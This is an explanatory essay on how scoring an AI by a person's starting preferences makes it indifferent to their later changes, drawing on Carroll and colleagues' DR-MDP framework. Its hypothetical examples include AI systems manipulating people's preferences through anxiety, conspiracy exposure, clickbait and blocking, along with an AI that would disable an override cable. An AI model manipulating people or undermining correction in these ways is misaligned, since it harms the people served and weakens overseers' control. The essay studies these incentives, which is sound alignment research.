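# Why an AI scored by a person's starting preferences is indifferent to how those preferences later change

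## Scoring an AI by the preferences a person starts with

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want. Engineers usually represent those wants with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing that happens, with higher numbers for things the person likes better. Training adjusts the system's behaviour to make the total as high as possible. Most methods keep the reward function fixed, even though people's preferences change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research finding that preferences shift with age, with hunger and as a decision draws near, and that people come to value an option more because they chose it.

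Designers have to decide which version of a person's preferences to use when scoring an AI. One option is to use the preferences the person had when the AI began to act. Later changes in what the person wants don't affect this score, so an AI that maximises it can leave the person changed or frustrated as a by-product of satisfying their original preferences.

### A model in which preferences can move

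*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard case. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The assistant can act on either her earlier preferences or her later ones.

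In a second version of the story, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually urging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports her bad habits. Alice ends up content, but she might have found that outcome horrifying when she made the first request.

The usual mathematical model of step-by-step choice, the Markov decision process (MDP), does not represent a person's changing preferences. In an MDP, the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A single reward function scores each step. A policy is a rule for what the AI does in each situation, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps that count toward the AI's total score. The AI's task is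 to find the policy with the highest expected total.

Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- S is the set of outside states, meaning everything in the model other than the person's preferences. For Alice this might include what is in her fridge and which meals she has ordered.
- Θ is the set of preference states. Each member θ fixes one reward function. Alice has at least two, which one could label "health first" and "food first".
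- A is the set of actions open to the AI, such as encouraging Alice, soothing her or placing an order.
- T is the transition rule, written T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ). It gives the probability of the next outside state and the next preference state together, given the present ones and the AI's action.
- Rθ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

Because T covers preference states as well as outside states, an action can change preferences. For example, a soothing conversation today can make it likelier that Alice is in the food-first state tomorrow. Because Rθ is a family of reward functions, the same event can receive two different numbers. Each function also scores events that happen while the person is in some other preference state. Health-first Alice has a view about what the assistant should do on the evening when food-first Alice wants a burger, and her original request expressed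 that view.

Carroll and colleagues call θ a "cognitive state" and include in it anything about the person that affects their evaluations, such as beliefs and emotions. They treat a person's current reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would output if applied to that person now. Present techniques cannot cleanly separate settled values from passing moods, so a change in θ may mean only that the person has eaten or formed a mistaken belief. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to model such things separately, but they think this is very hard.

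An ordinary MDP can also model changing preferences if θ is part of the state and a single reward function depends on it. But when Alice moves from one preference state to another, the designer must still decide which preferences to use to score that step. The natural default is to use her preferences at that moment. This is one contestable answer among several, and the ordinary notation makes it easy to adopt without noticing. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen how to score a whole course of events, an ordinary MDP can represent the same problem, if necessary by including the full history in the state. The DR-MDP therefore adds no expressive power once that choice is made, but it makes the choice explicit.

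Another way to avoid the problem is to assume that Alice has a single true reward function and that her apparent changes of mind are noise around it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists. They add that even if it did, learning it would require either a correct model of every bias in human feedback or feedback from a person in ideal conditions, fully informed and calm. Neither is available, so designers will still face at least the appearance of changing preferences.

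### Two ways to keep the score

Write θ₀ for the person's preference state at the start and θₜ for their state at step t. The initial-reward objective judges every step by the starting reward function:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Real-time reward judges each step by the reward function the person has at that step:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

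In both cases, the AI looks for the policy that maximizes the expected value of the sum. The formulas differ by one subscript. The first scores every day, including days Alice has not yet lived through, by the preferences she has at a single time, while the second scores each day by the preferences she has on that day.

Suppose health-first Alice gives +4 to a step in which the assistant encourages healthy eating and −6 to one in which it soothes her worries and orders fast food. Food-first Alice gives −2 and +10 to the same steps. The horizon is three steps, and Alice starts in the health-first state.

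| Course of events | Alice's state at each step | Initial-reward score | Real-time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant encourages, and Alice keeps her resolution | health, health, health | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| Assistant encourages, and Alice lapses after the first step | health, food, food | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Assistant soothes and orders fast food throughout | health, food, food | −6 − 6 − 6 = −18 | −6 + 10 + 10 = 14 |

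The first two rows tie on the initial-reward score, although Alice spends two steps resenting the assistant in the second. Soothing comes last by a wide margin on that score but first on the real-time score.

### Doing nothing as the point of comparison

Alice's preferences would shift somewhat even without an assistant, so we need a baseline to say that the assistant influenced them. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step. The natural evolution of a person's preferences is the course they would take under that policy. Formally, it is a probability distribution over sequences (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}), since nobody can say for certain what Alice would have come to want by herself. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution from this one.

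Suppose Alice would lapse in seven cases out of ten if left alone, but in only three with daily encouragement from the assistant. The assistant then influences her preferences, even though it is doing exactly what she asked. Influence in this sense is neither good nor bad, and the AI need not be aiming at it. The definition includes side effects as well as changes that raise the AI's score. Natural evolution is not necessarily good either, since Alice, left alone, may well return to the habits that made her ill.

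The baseline is also hard to define, because a recommender system has to show something and no choice of content obviously counts as doing nothing. In one toy example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving news as the do-nothing action because a system based on upvotes would probably serve news by default. They concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Why designers reach for the starting preferences

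In the last row of the table, soothing loses six points at the first step but gains twenty over the next two, because by then Alice is judging with preferences that the assistant gave her. The trouble with real-time reward is that an AI maximising it can score higher by making people easier to please, and a longer horizon gives it more steps to make up the initial loss.

The initial-reward objective seems to remove the AI's incentive to change a person's preferences. Alice's later preferences do not appear in the sum, so the AI cannot raise its score by getting a later Alice to rate it more highly. Carroll and colleagues find essentially this objective in an algorithm that Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2021 as one way to remove incentives for influence. They also see a rough philosophical counterpart in Derek Parfit's "present-aim theory", which holds that what is rational for a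 person to do depends on their present aims, with no special weight for the aims they will have later.

The initial-reward objective has two further advantages. First, it takes every number from one reward function, so it does not need to compare scores from different versions of a person. Real-time reward adds such scores together, which makes sense only if they lie on a common scale, and philosophers and economists dispute whether they do. Second, the initial-reward objective fits Alice's request that the assistant hold to her first instructions against her own later requests. Counting her later preferences in the score would defeat the purpose of that request.

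Carroll and colleagues nonetheless call the motivating idea mistaken. They accept that the objective removes the direct incentive to influence the person's preferences, but the best policy under it can still change them a great deal while pursuing another goal.

### How close training practice comes

Reward modelling is the closest practical equivalent to scoring an AI by θ₀, which no developer of a commercial assistant writes down directly. Developers first collect feedback from people and fit a reward model, a program that predicts how those people would rate what an AI does. They then use reinforcement learning (trial and error) to train the AI to score well on the reward model. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot. Its developers learn a personal reward model from a user, Charlie, as he is today, and then train the chatbot against that model over long simulated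 conversations. The chatbot is maximising the initial-reward objective, because every future session is scored by the preferences Charlie has today.

They present this as one possible interpretation of reward modelling, which requires several conditions. Giving feedback must not itself change Charlie. Training must run over many turns of conversation, because with a horizon of one step there is no later Charlie to disagree. The feedback must come from one person in one state of mind, or the reward model must have enough information to tell people and their states apart.

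Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots, fails these conditions. Raters compare single responses after reading them. Carroll and colleagues liken this to judging by the preferences a person has at the end or, if each reply counts as a step, to optimising one step at a time. The reward model also pools many raters, and the resulting mixture may not match any actual person in any actual state. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compared individual and pooled rankings of models for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The average correlation was only 0.04 under one standard method and 0.43 under another. These figures are too far apart for either to deserve much trust as a measurement, but under both methods the pooled ranking describes the average user poorly.

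If a pooled reward model's outputs do not respond to changes in the user, the user's later preferences do not affect the score, whoever's preferences the model encodes. Freezing the model's parameters does not guarantee this. Suppose a frozen model predicts the rating a user would give at each moment, and the conversation so far reveals how the user's opinions have changed. The model's outputs then follow θₜ, and an AI that trains on it is maximising real-time reward. Whether later preferences affect the score depends on the standpoint from which people gave the feedback.

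When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024, training chatbots over long horizons on one person's initial preferences was more plausible than established. *CollabLLM* (2025) still described language models as typically trained with rewards for the next turn only, and it proposed scoring a response by its estimated effect on the rest of a simulated conversation. Work since then has come closer to combining long-horizon training with a person's initial preferences.

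The closest match is *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which trains a chatbot over whole conversations with simulated users, as a teacher in one setting and a fitness adviser in another. Each user has a type u, such as a learning style or personality, and the reward for a response, R(sₜ, aₜ | u), depends on that type. The type is "assumed fixed throughout the conversation", so replacing u with θ₀ gives the initial-reward objective, except that a discount makes later steps count for less. The chatbot does not know u at the start, but it updates its belief about u with each reply and earns a bonus for guessing better. If a real student's tastes changed halfway through, such a system would treat the change as evidence that it had misjudged the student's type at the start. Wan and colleagues note that users evolve over time, and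 they give this as a reason to learn about people during the conversation instead of beforehand.

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fixes preferences even more firmly. It defines 20 preferences about how an agent should interact, such as asking no questions or asking only at the beginning, and gives each its own reward function. The agent does software and research tasks for a simulated user who has one of these preferences, and the matching reward function scores the whole interaction. Training on 12 of the 20 raised the agent's score for following preferences on software tasks from 69 to 89 out of 100, averaged over all 20. An unnoticed change in these preferences about manners would do little damage, but the training has the same structure as the initial-reward objective, because the agent's personalisation score depends only on the preference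 the simulated user starts with.

Simulated users may also be steadier than real ones by design. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training the simulator with a reward for staying consistent with its assigned persona. This is a sensible way to keep simulators from drifting from their personas, but it also discourages them from being persuaded of anything that conflicts with those personas. An assistant trained with such users will encounter few whose preferences have changed.

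Other recent systems use only part of this approach. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) conditions its reward model on a persona drawn from a user's past conversations, which approximates θ₀ fairly well, but it scores single candidate responses. *MIMESIS* (2026) has the long horizon and a frozen user simulator, but it rewards task completion instead of using a personal reward model. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the assistant maximise the average rating that a simulated user gives across the turns of a conversation. If the simulated user's standards can drift during the conversation, this is real-time reward. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) keeps updating its representation of each user during use, so the target changes as the person does.

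It is still hard to train a reward model that judges personalised responses well. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that such models reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, about as well as the stronger language models did when used as judges. Trained human annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so part of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of the task itself. An AI that maximises such a model's score over a long conversation is therefore optimising for a rough estimate of the preferences the person started with.

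## Why later preferences carry no value in the score

The initial-reward objective has no term for what Alice comes to want after the AI starts work. Three short derivations show the consequences. They assume that the AI knows her starting preference state θ₀ and can predict the effects of its actions, so the results don't depend on the AI making a mistake.

### Step 1: the same events get the same score

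Write τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, …, s_H) for a complete course of outside states and actions, leaving out the person's preference states. The expected score of a policy π is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{\text{IR}}] = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \pi) \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The inner sum depends only on τ and θ₀, so two policies that give every τ the same probability have the same expected score, even if the person's preferences turn out differently under each.

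Suppose Alice's assistant has to write to her tomorrow about a missed target. It can send a stern message or a kind one, and she is equally likely to wake up resilient or fragile. One policy sends the stern message if she is resilient and the kind one if she is fragile. Another policy does the reverse. Both policies send each message half the time. If Alice also eats the same dinners afterwards in every case, the policies get the same score and training favours neither, even if the first leaves her confident and the second leaves her hating the whole project.

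### Step 2: no later preference is worth paying for

Now suppose outside events do not depend on the person's preference state. Given the present outside state s and the AI's action a, the next outside state s′ has the same probability, P(s′ | s, a), whatever the person currently wants. Let Vₜ(s, θ) be the highest expected score the AI can still collect from step t onward.

Backward induction starts at the end and works towards the beginning. After the last step there is nothing left to collect, so V_H is zero for every θ. Suppose next that the value at step t+1 depends only on the outside state. Then

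$$V_t(s,\theta) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R_{\theta_0}(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

The right-hand side does not contain the current θ, so the value at step t also depends only on the outside state. Repeating the argument back to the first step proves the result for every step.

The AI would give up at most the difference between the two values to move the person from θ to θ′, and that difference is zero. It would also give up nothing to prevent the move. This holds for improvements as well as harms. For example, the assistant's score would not rise if Alice came to enjoy vegetables.

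The AI also has no reason to find out what the person now wants. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "value of information" for cases where observing something before a decision would raise the best achievable score. Under the assumption of this step, the best action is the same for every θ, so observing θ has no such value. If asking Alice whether she is still happy with the arrangement lowered the score by even a hundredth of a point, the assistant would score higher by not asking. If the AI is unsure about θ₀, her answer has some value, but only as evidence of what she wanted at the start.

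### Step 3: a tiny gain outweighs any later loss

Suppose policy π beats policy π′ by a small amount ε on the initial-reward score. Neither total includes the values that other preference states assign to events, so changing those values does not change the ranking. Even if the later self assigns −M to every step under π, the AI still chooses π, however large M is.

Suppose a harsher style of encouragement gets Alice to eat slightly better, and her starting self rates it 4.01 a day instead of 4.00. Her later self rates it −1,000 a day instead of −2. The assistant adopts the harsher style because it scores 0.01 a day higher by her starting preferences.

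The initial-reward objective gives the later self's preferences a weight of zero, so no loss to the later self, however large, lowers the score. With a weight of even 0.001, the daily loss of 998 would count as 0.998 and outweigh the gain of 0.01. This comparison assumes that both selves' numbers are on a common scale.

Carroll and colleagues likewise say that the objective can lead to arbitrarily poor real-time reward. Their model allows this because it separates how people behave from how they judge events, so later Alice can hate every dinner and still eat it.

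### People act on what they want

People who hate their dinner usually act on it. Alice can order a burger, argue with the assistant or delete it. Her preference state then affects outside events, so the assumption behind the backward induction fails.

Suppose her starting self gives +4 to an evening when she eats the meal the assistant planned and −6 to an evening when she orders fast food instead. She sticks to the plan nine times in ten in the health-first state and three times in ten in the food-first state. The expected score per evening is therefore 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3 in the health-first state and 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 6 = −3 in the food-first state. With two evenings left, and if her state does not change by itself, the assistant would give up to 12 points to keep her in the health-first state.

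Later Alice's preferences now have value to the assistant, but only because they affect what she does. How she feels about it still has no value in itself. If two preference states led her to behave identically, but one left her contented and the other miserable, the assistant would again be indifferent between them.

The most useful preferences don't have to be the ones Alice started with, either. If she were terrified of heart disease, she might stick to the plan more reliably than health-first Alice did. The initial-reward objective would then give the assistant a reason to frighten her, even though the score comes entirely from her original preferences.

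How much θ matters in this way depends on how much the person still does for themselves. An AI that manages someone's investments without consulting them nearly meets the conditions of the backward induction, so it has little reason either to manipulate its client's preferences or to notice that they have changed.

### Moving a target in order to meet it

Carroll and colleagues describe a man who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, an example they admit is rather implausible. He always drinks one unit less than he aims to. An AI can do nothing, or it can make him more anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three or four units. His reward function has one term for disappointment at missing the target and another for worry about his water intake.

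If the AI does nothing, he keeps drinking one unit, which his starting self scores at −1. If the AI raises his target to three, he drinks two units, which his starting self wanted and scores at 0. His new self, who is anxious and still one unit short, scores it at −5. Over ten days in the new state, the initial-reward score is 0 and the real-time score is −50, while ten days of inaction give −10 on both. An AI that maximises the initial-reward score over two or more steps therefore raises the target.

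Raising his target is instrumental influence, because the AI needs the higher target to get him to drink two units of water. If the AI said all the same things but his target stayed at two, he would keep drinking one unit and the score would fall back to −1. The unhappiness that comes with the higher target is a by-product, since the AI would score just as well if he aimed for three units and felt fine about it.

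The result also depends on the actions available to the AI. Suppose it could put a second glass of water on his desk each morning, and that he would drink it. If he initially cares only about how much he drinks, both methods score 0 and the AI is indifferent between them. The harmless method makes the harmful one unnecessary, but the score still gives the AI no reason to avoid the harmful one.

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the preference change is more purely a by-product. Bob uses a system that can expose him to conspiracy theories. Exposure makes him a believer or keeps him one, and if the system does nothing, he returns to his ordinary opinions. Suppose he is already a believer when the AI starts work. As a believer, he assigns +100 to every exposure, including any that happen after he stops believing. So the AI's best policy is to expose him at every step, and if he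 returns to his ordinary opinions by chance, to convert him back.

Bob's beliefs cannot affect anything the score counts, because the model has only one outside state, so the backward induction applies exactly. The AI would earn the same 100 points for the exposure if it had no effect on his opinions. It would give up no points to keep Bob a believer, although he remains one for as long as it operates, which makes it look as if the AI is working to preserve his beliefs. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an AI assistant pushes an unhappy poet into a career that he then comes to dislike. His dislike does not affect the score.

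### Keeping a person as they were

Carroll and colleagues use the term "reward lock-in" for cases where an AI unnaturally keeps someone in a particular preference state. They adapt the term from discussions of "value lock-in", where advanced AI fixes the values of whole societies, and apply it to one person over the course of an interaction. Lock-in is a by-product in Bob's case, but it can also be instrumental, as in their variant of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

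A human and a robot make soup together. Somebody has to put three onions into a pot for each soup, and somebody has to fetch a plate and deliver the finished dish to the counter. A dish is worth 25 points. The human also enjoys one job more than the other, to a degree set by θ, a number between 0 and 1:

$$R_\theta = \Delta\text{score} + \theta \cdot [\text{onion delivered}] + (1-\theta)\cdot[\text{plate delivered}]$$

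Each bracket equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. Doing a job makes the human like it more. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0.

Suppose the human starts at θ = 0 and enjoys only the plate work. While wandering around the kitchen, they could pick up an onion and drop it into a pot, which would help the team with almost no effort. But this would move θ to ½. For each dish, the onion work would then bring them 3 × ½ = 1.5 points of enjoyment and the plate work only 0.5, so they would want to switch to onions. The initial-reward score still uses their starting preferences, which give one point for each plate and nothing for delivering onions. A robot that maximises this score therefore has a reason to block the human from putting the onion in the pot.

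The human's changing tastes matter here because they affect which job the human does. But the robot has a fairly weak reason to block the onion. Each plate the human no longer delivers lowers the score by one point under the starting preferences, while an onion is a third of a dish and so worth about eight points. If blocking the onion really loses the team a third of a dish, the robot gains only if it preserves more than eight plate deliveries. Carroll and colleagues do not work out this trade-off. On their numbers, lock-in raises the score only if the game is long or the team can easily replace the onion.

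Under real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to change the human's tastes, whereas the initial-reward objective gives it an incentive to preserve them. A human who has come to love onions can earn up to two points more per dish than one who loves plates, so the robot can raise its real-time score by blocking the plates until the human gives up and starts on the onions. Both objectives therefore give the robot a reason to interfere with the human's movements.

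An AI can also protect its score from a person's later self by leaving her preferences alone and stopping them from affecting events. Alice's assistant could take over all her food orders and refuse any changes. Her lapses would then make no difference to dinner, so the assistant would no longer gain anything by preventing them. Alice asked for something close to this. The assistant's score is the same whether her later objections are a passing temptation, in which case refusing them is loyal, or a real change of mind, in which case refusing them locks her in.

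Periodically updating the AI's model of a person's preferences may not free the person from preferences the AI has locked in. Carroll and colleagues point out that the person may express the same preferences when developers next collect feedback. Bob, for example, would still believe in conspiracy theories and ask for more of them.

### Two definitions of an incentive to influence

Researchers disagree about whether an AI like Bob's has an incentive to influence him. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates incentives for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person's preferences, relative to the inaction policy π_noop:

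$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every optimal } \pi^*$$

Their most extreme example is an objective that rewards an AI only for acting at random. If random behaviour happens to shift people's preferences, then by this definition the objective creates an incentive for influence, even though those preferences do not affect the score.

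The rival definition comes from work on causal influence diagrams. These are graphs with nodes for an agent's decision, for facts about the world and for the agent's utility, which is the score it maximises. Arrows show what affects what. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, say that an agent has a control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, there is some situation and some alternative decision d for which

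$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \text{situation}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \text{situation}\,]$$

The left-hand side describes a hypothetical case in which the agent makes its usual decision, but X takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen d instead. If the expected score changes, the agent's effect on X matters to its score. This is the same check as imagining that the AI makes its speech about dehydration but the man's target stays at two.

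Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram allows for a control incentive on a variable X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. In their example, a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer can have a control incentive on attendance. Illness among students also matters, but the decision cannot affect it, so the lecturer has no incentive to control it. Under an earlier definition, based on what an agent would change if it could change anything, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so.

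Everitt and colleagues call this an "instrumental control incentive" and apply the term to a system that recommends posts. The posts affect a user's opinions, and both affect what the user clicks on. If the system is scored by clicks, a path runs from the posts through the opinions to the score, so the system may gain by making opinions more predictable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses a simple diagram to show the converse, that a system has no such incentive to control a variable that does not influence its reward.

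These definitions cover a single decision, but choosing a whole policy at the start can count as one. This lets us compare them with Carroll and colleagues' definition in four cases, all scored by starting preferences.

| Case | Do the best policies change preferences, compared with inaction? | Does the score depend on the AI's effect on preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob starts as a believer, and the AI keeps exposing him | Yes | No |
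| The AI raises the man's water target to three | Yes | Yes |
| Alice would stay health-first if left alone, any action would tempt her to lapse, and the assistant does nothing | No | Yes |
| Bob starts with ordinary opinions, and the AI does nothing | No | No |

Carroll and colleagues describe their definition as the broader one, and it does include side effects that the causal definition leaves out. But the third row shows a case that only the causal definition covers. The assistant there holds back because a lapse would lower its score. It has a stake in Alice's preferences and would interfere if they began to drift, but for now they follow their natural course, so this counts as no influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition.

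The causal definition is better for predicting what an AI will do when circumstances change. If a preference change is only a by-product, developers can offer an equally good method that avoids it, and the AI can switch without lowering its score, whereas removing an instrumental change would lower it. Carroll and colleagues' definition is better for finding the people an AI will affect, and knowing which kind of influence they are under doesn't help Bob or the man with the water target. Carroll and colleagues chose their definition partly because earlier work assumed that accidental effects are usually milder than deliberate ones, and they doubt that this holds in many real settings.

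The definitions can also give different answers when training differs from use. Wan and colleagues' simulated students have a type that never changes, so a chatbot trained on them cannot learn to exploit changes in preference. It has no incentive to influence anyone under the causal definition, if that definition is applied to the training setup. Real students' preferences may still change when they use the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues judge incentives by how the real environment behaves, so their definition can count those changes.

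### Planning for a change of reward function

So far the AI has kept to θ₀ for the whole horizon. It could instead adopt the person's current preferences at each step and make a fresh plan by them, choosing the action that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_k, a_k, s_{k+1})\right]$$

At step t, the AI judges the whole future by θₜ, the person's preferences at that step. At the next step, it discards its plan and makes a new one using θₜ₊₁. Carroll and colleagues match this procedure to a 2021 algorithm by Tom Everitt and colleagues. The algorithm comes from work on reward tampering, where an AI raises its score by interfering with the way people score it. That work concerns changes to the AI's own reward function, and Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to changes in a person's preferences.

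Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that plan around preference changes from agents that do not. The distinction matters in Alice's case. In the earlier figures, a step of encouragement scores +4 under her health-first preferences, and a step of soothing and fast food scores −6. If she lapses overnight, tomorrow's assistant will adopt her new preferences and order the fast food.

If today's assistant does not take this into account, it plans as though it will keep encouraging her whatever happens, and expects +4 a day whether or not she lapses. It would then give up no points to prevent the lapse, provided her preferences affect nothing else. If it does take this into account, it expects a lapse to change each remaining day's score from +4 to −6 by her present preferences. With two days left, it would give up to 20 points to prevent the lapse.

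This gives θ value as a means even if Alice never acts, because the AI's later actions now depend on her preferences. An AI that knows it will serve her later preferences has a reason to stop her from developing them. The less far-sighted version has no such reason, and it still serves her new preferences once she has them.

Making a fresh plan each time, based on the person's current preferences, corrects some of the neglect. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait leaves users disillusioned with a recommender system. An AI that keeps to the starting preferences goes on serving clickbait even after users are sick of it. An AI that replans switches to news once users are disillusioned, but does nothing to prevent the disillusionment. Replanning would make matters worse for the water drinker. Once his target is three, an AI scoring by that target has to raise it to four to get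 him to drink three.

### Indifference on purpose

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke's 2017 paper *"Indifference" Methods for Managing Agent Rewards* describes ways to make an AI indifferent to certain changes. One aim is to let people replace an AI's reward function without giving the AI a reason to resist the change or to bring it about.

One method is to adjust the AI's score to offset the effect of changing its reward function. Suppose an AI expects 12 more points if it keeps its current reward function and 5 if engineers replace it. It would gain 7 points by preventing the replacement. If the engineers add 7 points to its score when they make the replacement, it expects 12 either way. In general, the adjustment equals the value the AI expected under the old reward function minus the value it expects under the new one. The AI then has nothing to gain by making the replacement more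 or less likely.

The compensating reward in Armstrong and O'Rourke's method makes an AI indifferent to whether its reward function changes. The initial-reward objective produces a similar indifference to changes in a person's preferences when those preferences don't affect outside events. After a change, Armstrong and O'Rourke's AI fully pursues its new reward function, but an AI under the initial-reward objective keeps serving the person's old preferences for as long as it runs and places no value on the new ones.

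The reasoning in the third derivation also shows a weakness of deliberate indifference, which is that an AI indifferent to replacement has no reason to keep the means of replacement working. If the engineers' override depends on a cable, and removing the cable would raise the AI's score by a hundredth of a point, the AI will remove it.

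## How later selves end up changed or frustrated

An AI that maximises the initial-reward objective doesn't harm everyone it serves. Alice may keep her resolution for years and be grateful throughout. How her later self fares depends on whether her preferences have changed and whether what the assistant is doing satisfies the preferences she has by then.

We can define satisfaction without comparing reward values between selves. A later self is content with the AI if it is already following one of the policies that rank highest under her reward function for the remaining steps. Otherwise, she is frustrated. This definition concerns only the AI's conduct, so she can be content with the AI even when other things in her life are going badly.

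| | Later self is content with what the AI does | Later self wants the AI to do something else |
|---|---|---|
| Same preferences as at the start | Alice keeps her resolution; Charlie never questions his unhealthy habits of thought | Only if the AI misjudged the starting preferences |
| Changed preferences | Taylor, who couldn't choose a career, settles happily into one | Derek hates being a poet; readers are sick of clickbait |

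The top right-hand box is nearly empty because a policy that maximises a sum of rewards from the first step also maximises the rest of the sum from any later situation it leads to. So if Alice still has her starting preferences, she ranks the assistant's policy as highly as any other. She can be frustrated only if the assistant got those preferences wrong. A better estimate would fix that, but the problems in the bottom row remain even if the estimate is perfect.

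A change in preferences doesn't always leave the later self frustrated. Carroll and colleagues call a setting "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every preference state the person could reach. In an unambiguous setting, at least one policy is best according to all of them. An AI scored by the starting preferences can then frustrate a later self only if several policies tie for best under those preferences and it picks one that is worse under the later preferences.

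### A poet who stops wanting to write

Carroll and colleagues adapt the Writer's Curse from Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In this case, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he lives as a poet, though, he will be averse to that life.

The model has two outside states (Derek writes poetry or he doesn't), two preference states (ambitious and unhappy) and two actions (motivate him or do nothing). Derek starts out ambitious and not writing. Let g be the extra value that ambitious Derek places on a step spent as a poet over a step spent not writing. If the AI motivates him and he spends k steps as a poet, its score is gk higher than if it had done nothing. Derek, now in the unhappy state, dislikes being a poet and rates each of those steps at −10. After 20 steps,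 the AI's score is 20g higher and Derek's ratings add up to −200. The AI will keep motivating him as long as g is positive.

Derek knew that poetry might not make him happy, but that does not mean he had accepted the −10. A reward function represents what a person wants as well as how he feels, so a miserable poet who still wanted above all to write would rate his life highly, and the AI would be doing what he wished. But Derek loses the ambition, and the AI keeps motivating him to fulfil a wish that nobody holds any longer.

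The AI gains nothing from his unhappiness and would score just as well if he loved the work. But under a working definition from Carroll and colleagues, its objective still steers him towards unhappiness. They define an objective as creating an incentive for influence "towards" a preference state if that state is the most likely one at the end under any optimal policy but not under inaction. This definition includes side effects, as does their broader definition of influence.

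The AI's first move can be defended. Derek wanted something badly and lacked the will to begin, and a good friend might have pushed him too. The friend would stop on seeing that he hated it, and so would the replanning AI of the previous section. Carroll and colleagues find that this AI leaves Derek alone once he is unhappy, but still pushes him into poetry while he is ambitious.

### Readers who learn from experience

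In the clickbait example from the previous section, readers rate clickbait above news until it disillusions them. Their ratings then fall, and they would prefer news. An AI trained on the initial-reward objective still serves clickbait at every step, because lost trust can't lower its score.

Real-time reward does better here. An AI that maximises it serves news at every step except the last, when it serves clickbait because there is no later trust to lose. Counting later ratings protects people in this case, although designers usually worry that it will lead an AI to manipulate them.

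For the same reason, a longer horizon doesn't prevent clickbait under the initial-reward objective, but only adds more steps of it. A longer horizon helps when the system is trying to maximise clicks and disappointed users eventually click less. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that its test succeeded.

It is also doubtful that the readers wanted clickbait to begin with. People click on a headline before they have read the article, and Carroll and colleagues point out that current techniques will treat those clicks as evidence of a preference. The disillusioned reader has arguably found out what she wanted all along. But her discovery counts as a later preference, which has no weight in the AI's score, so a mistake in the first measurement affects the score for the whole horizon. A designer could try to estimate what readers would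 want if they knew what clickbait was like, but that means predicting what they will learn from experience.

Unlike the readers in the example, real readers can also leave. If the starting preferences give value to articles only when someone reads them, the AI loses points whenever a reader leaves, so it has a reason to keep people reading. It could do that by serving better articles or by making the habit harder to break, and it would get the same score for the same amount of reading either way.

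### How the examples come out

Carroll and colleagues list the best policy for each of their five main examples under each of eight objectives, and judge whether the AI strikes an acceptable balance between the person's different selves. In one example, Diana has an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. The results below are for the initial-reward objective.

| Example | Starting preferences | What the AI does | Carroll and colleagues' verdict |
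|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and conspiracy theories | Ordinary opinions | Nothing | Desirable |
| Bob and conspiracy theories | Believer | Exposes him at every step | Undesirable |
| Derek and poetry | Ambitious | Motivates him at every step | Undesirable |
| Clickbait | Normal | Serves clickbait at every step | Undesirable |
| Diana and her trainer | Tired | Leaves her alone | Desirable, with reservations |
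| Diana and her trainer | Energised | Nudges her at every step | Hard to assess |
| The water drinker | Wants two units a day | Raises his target to three | Hard to assess |

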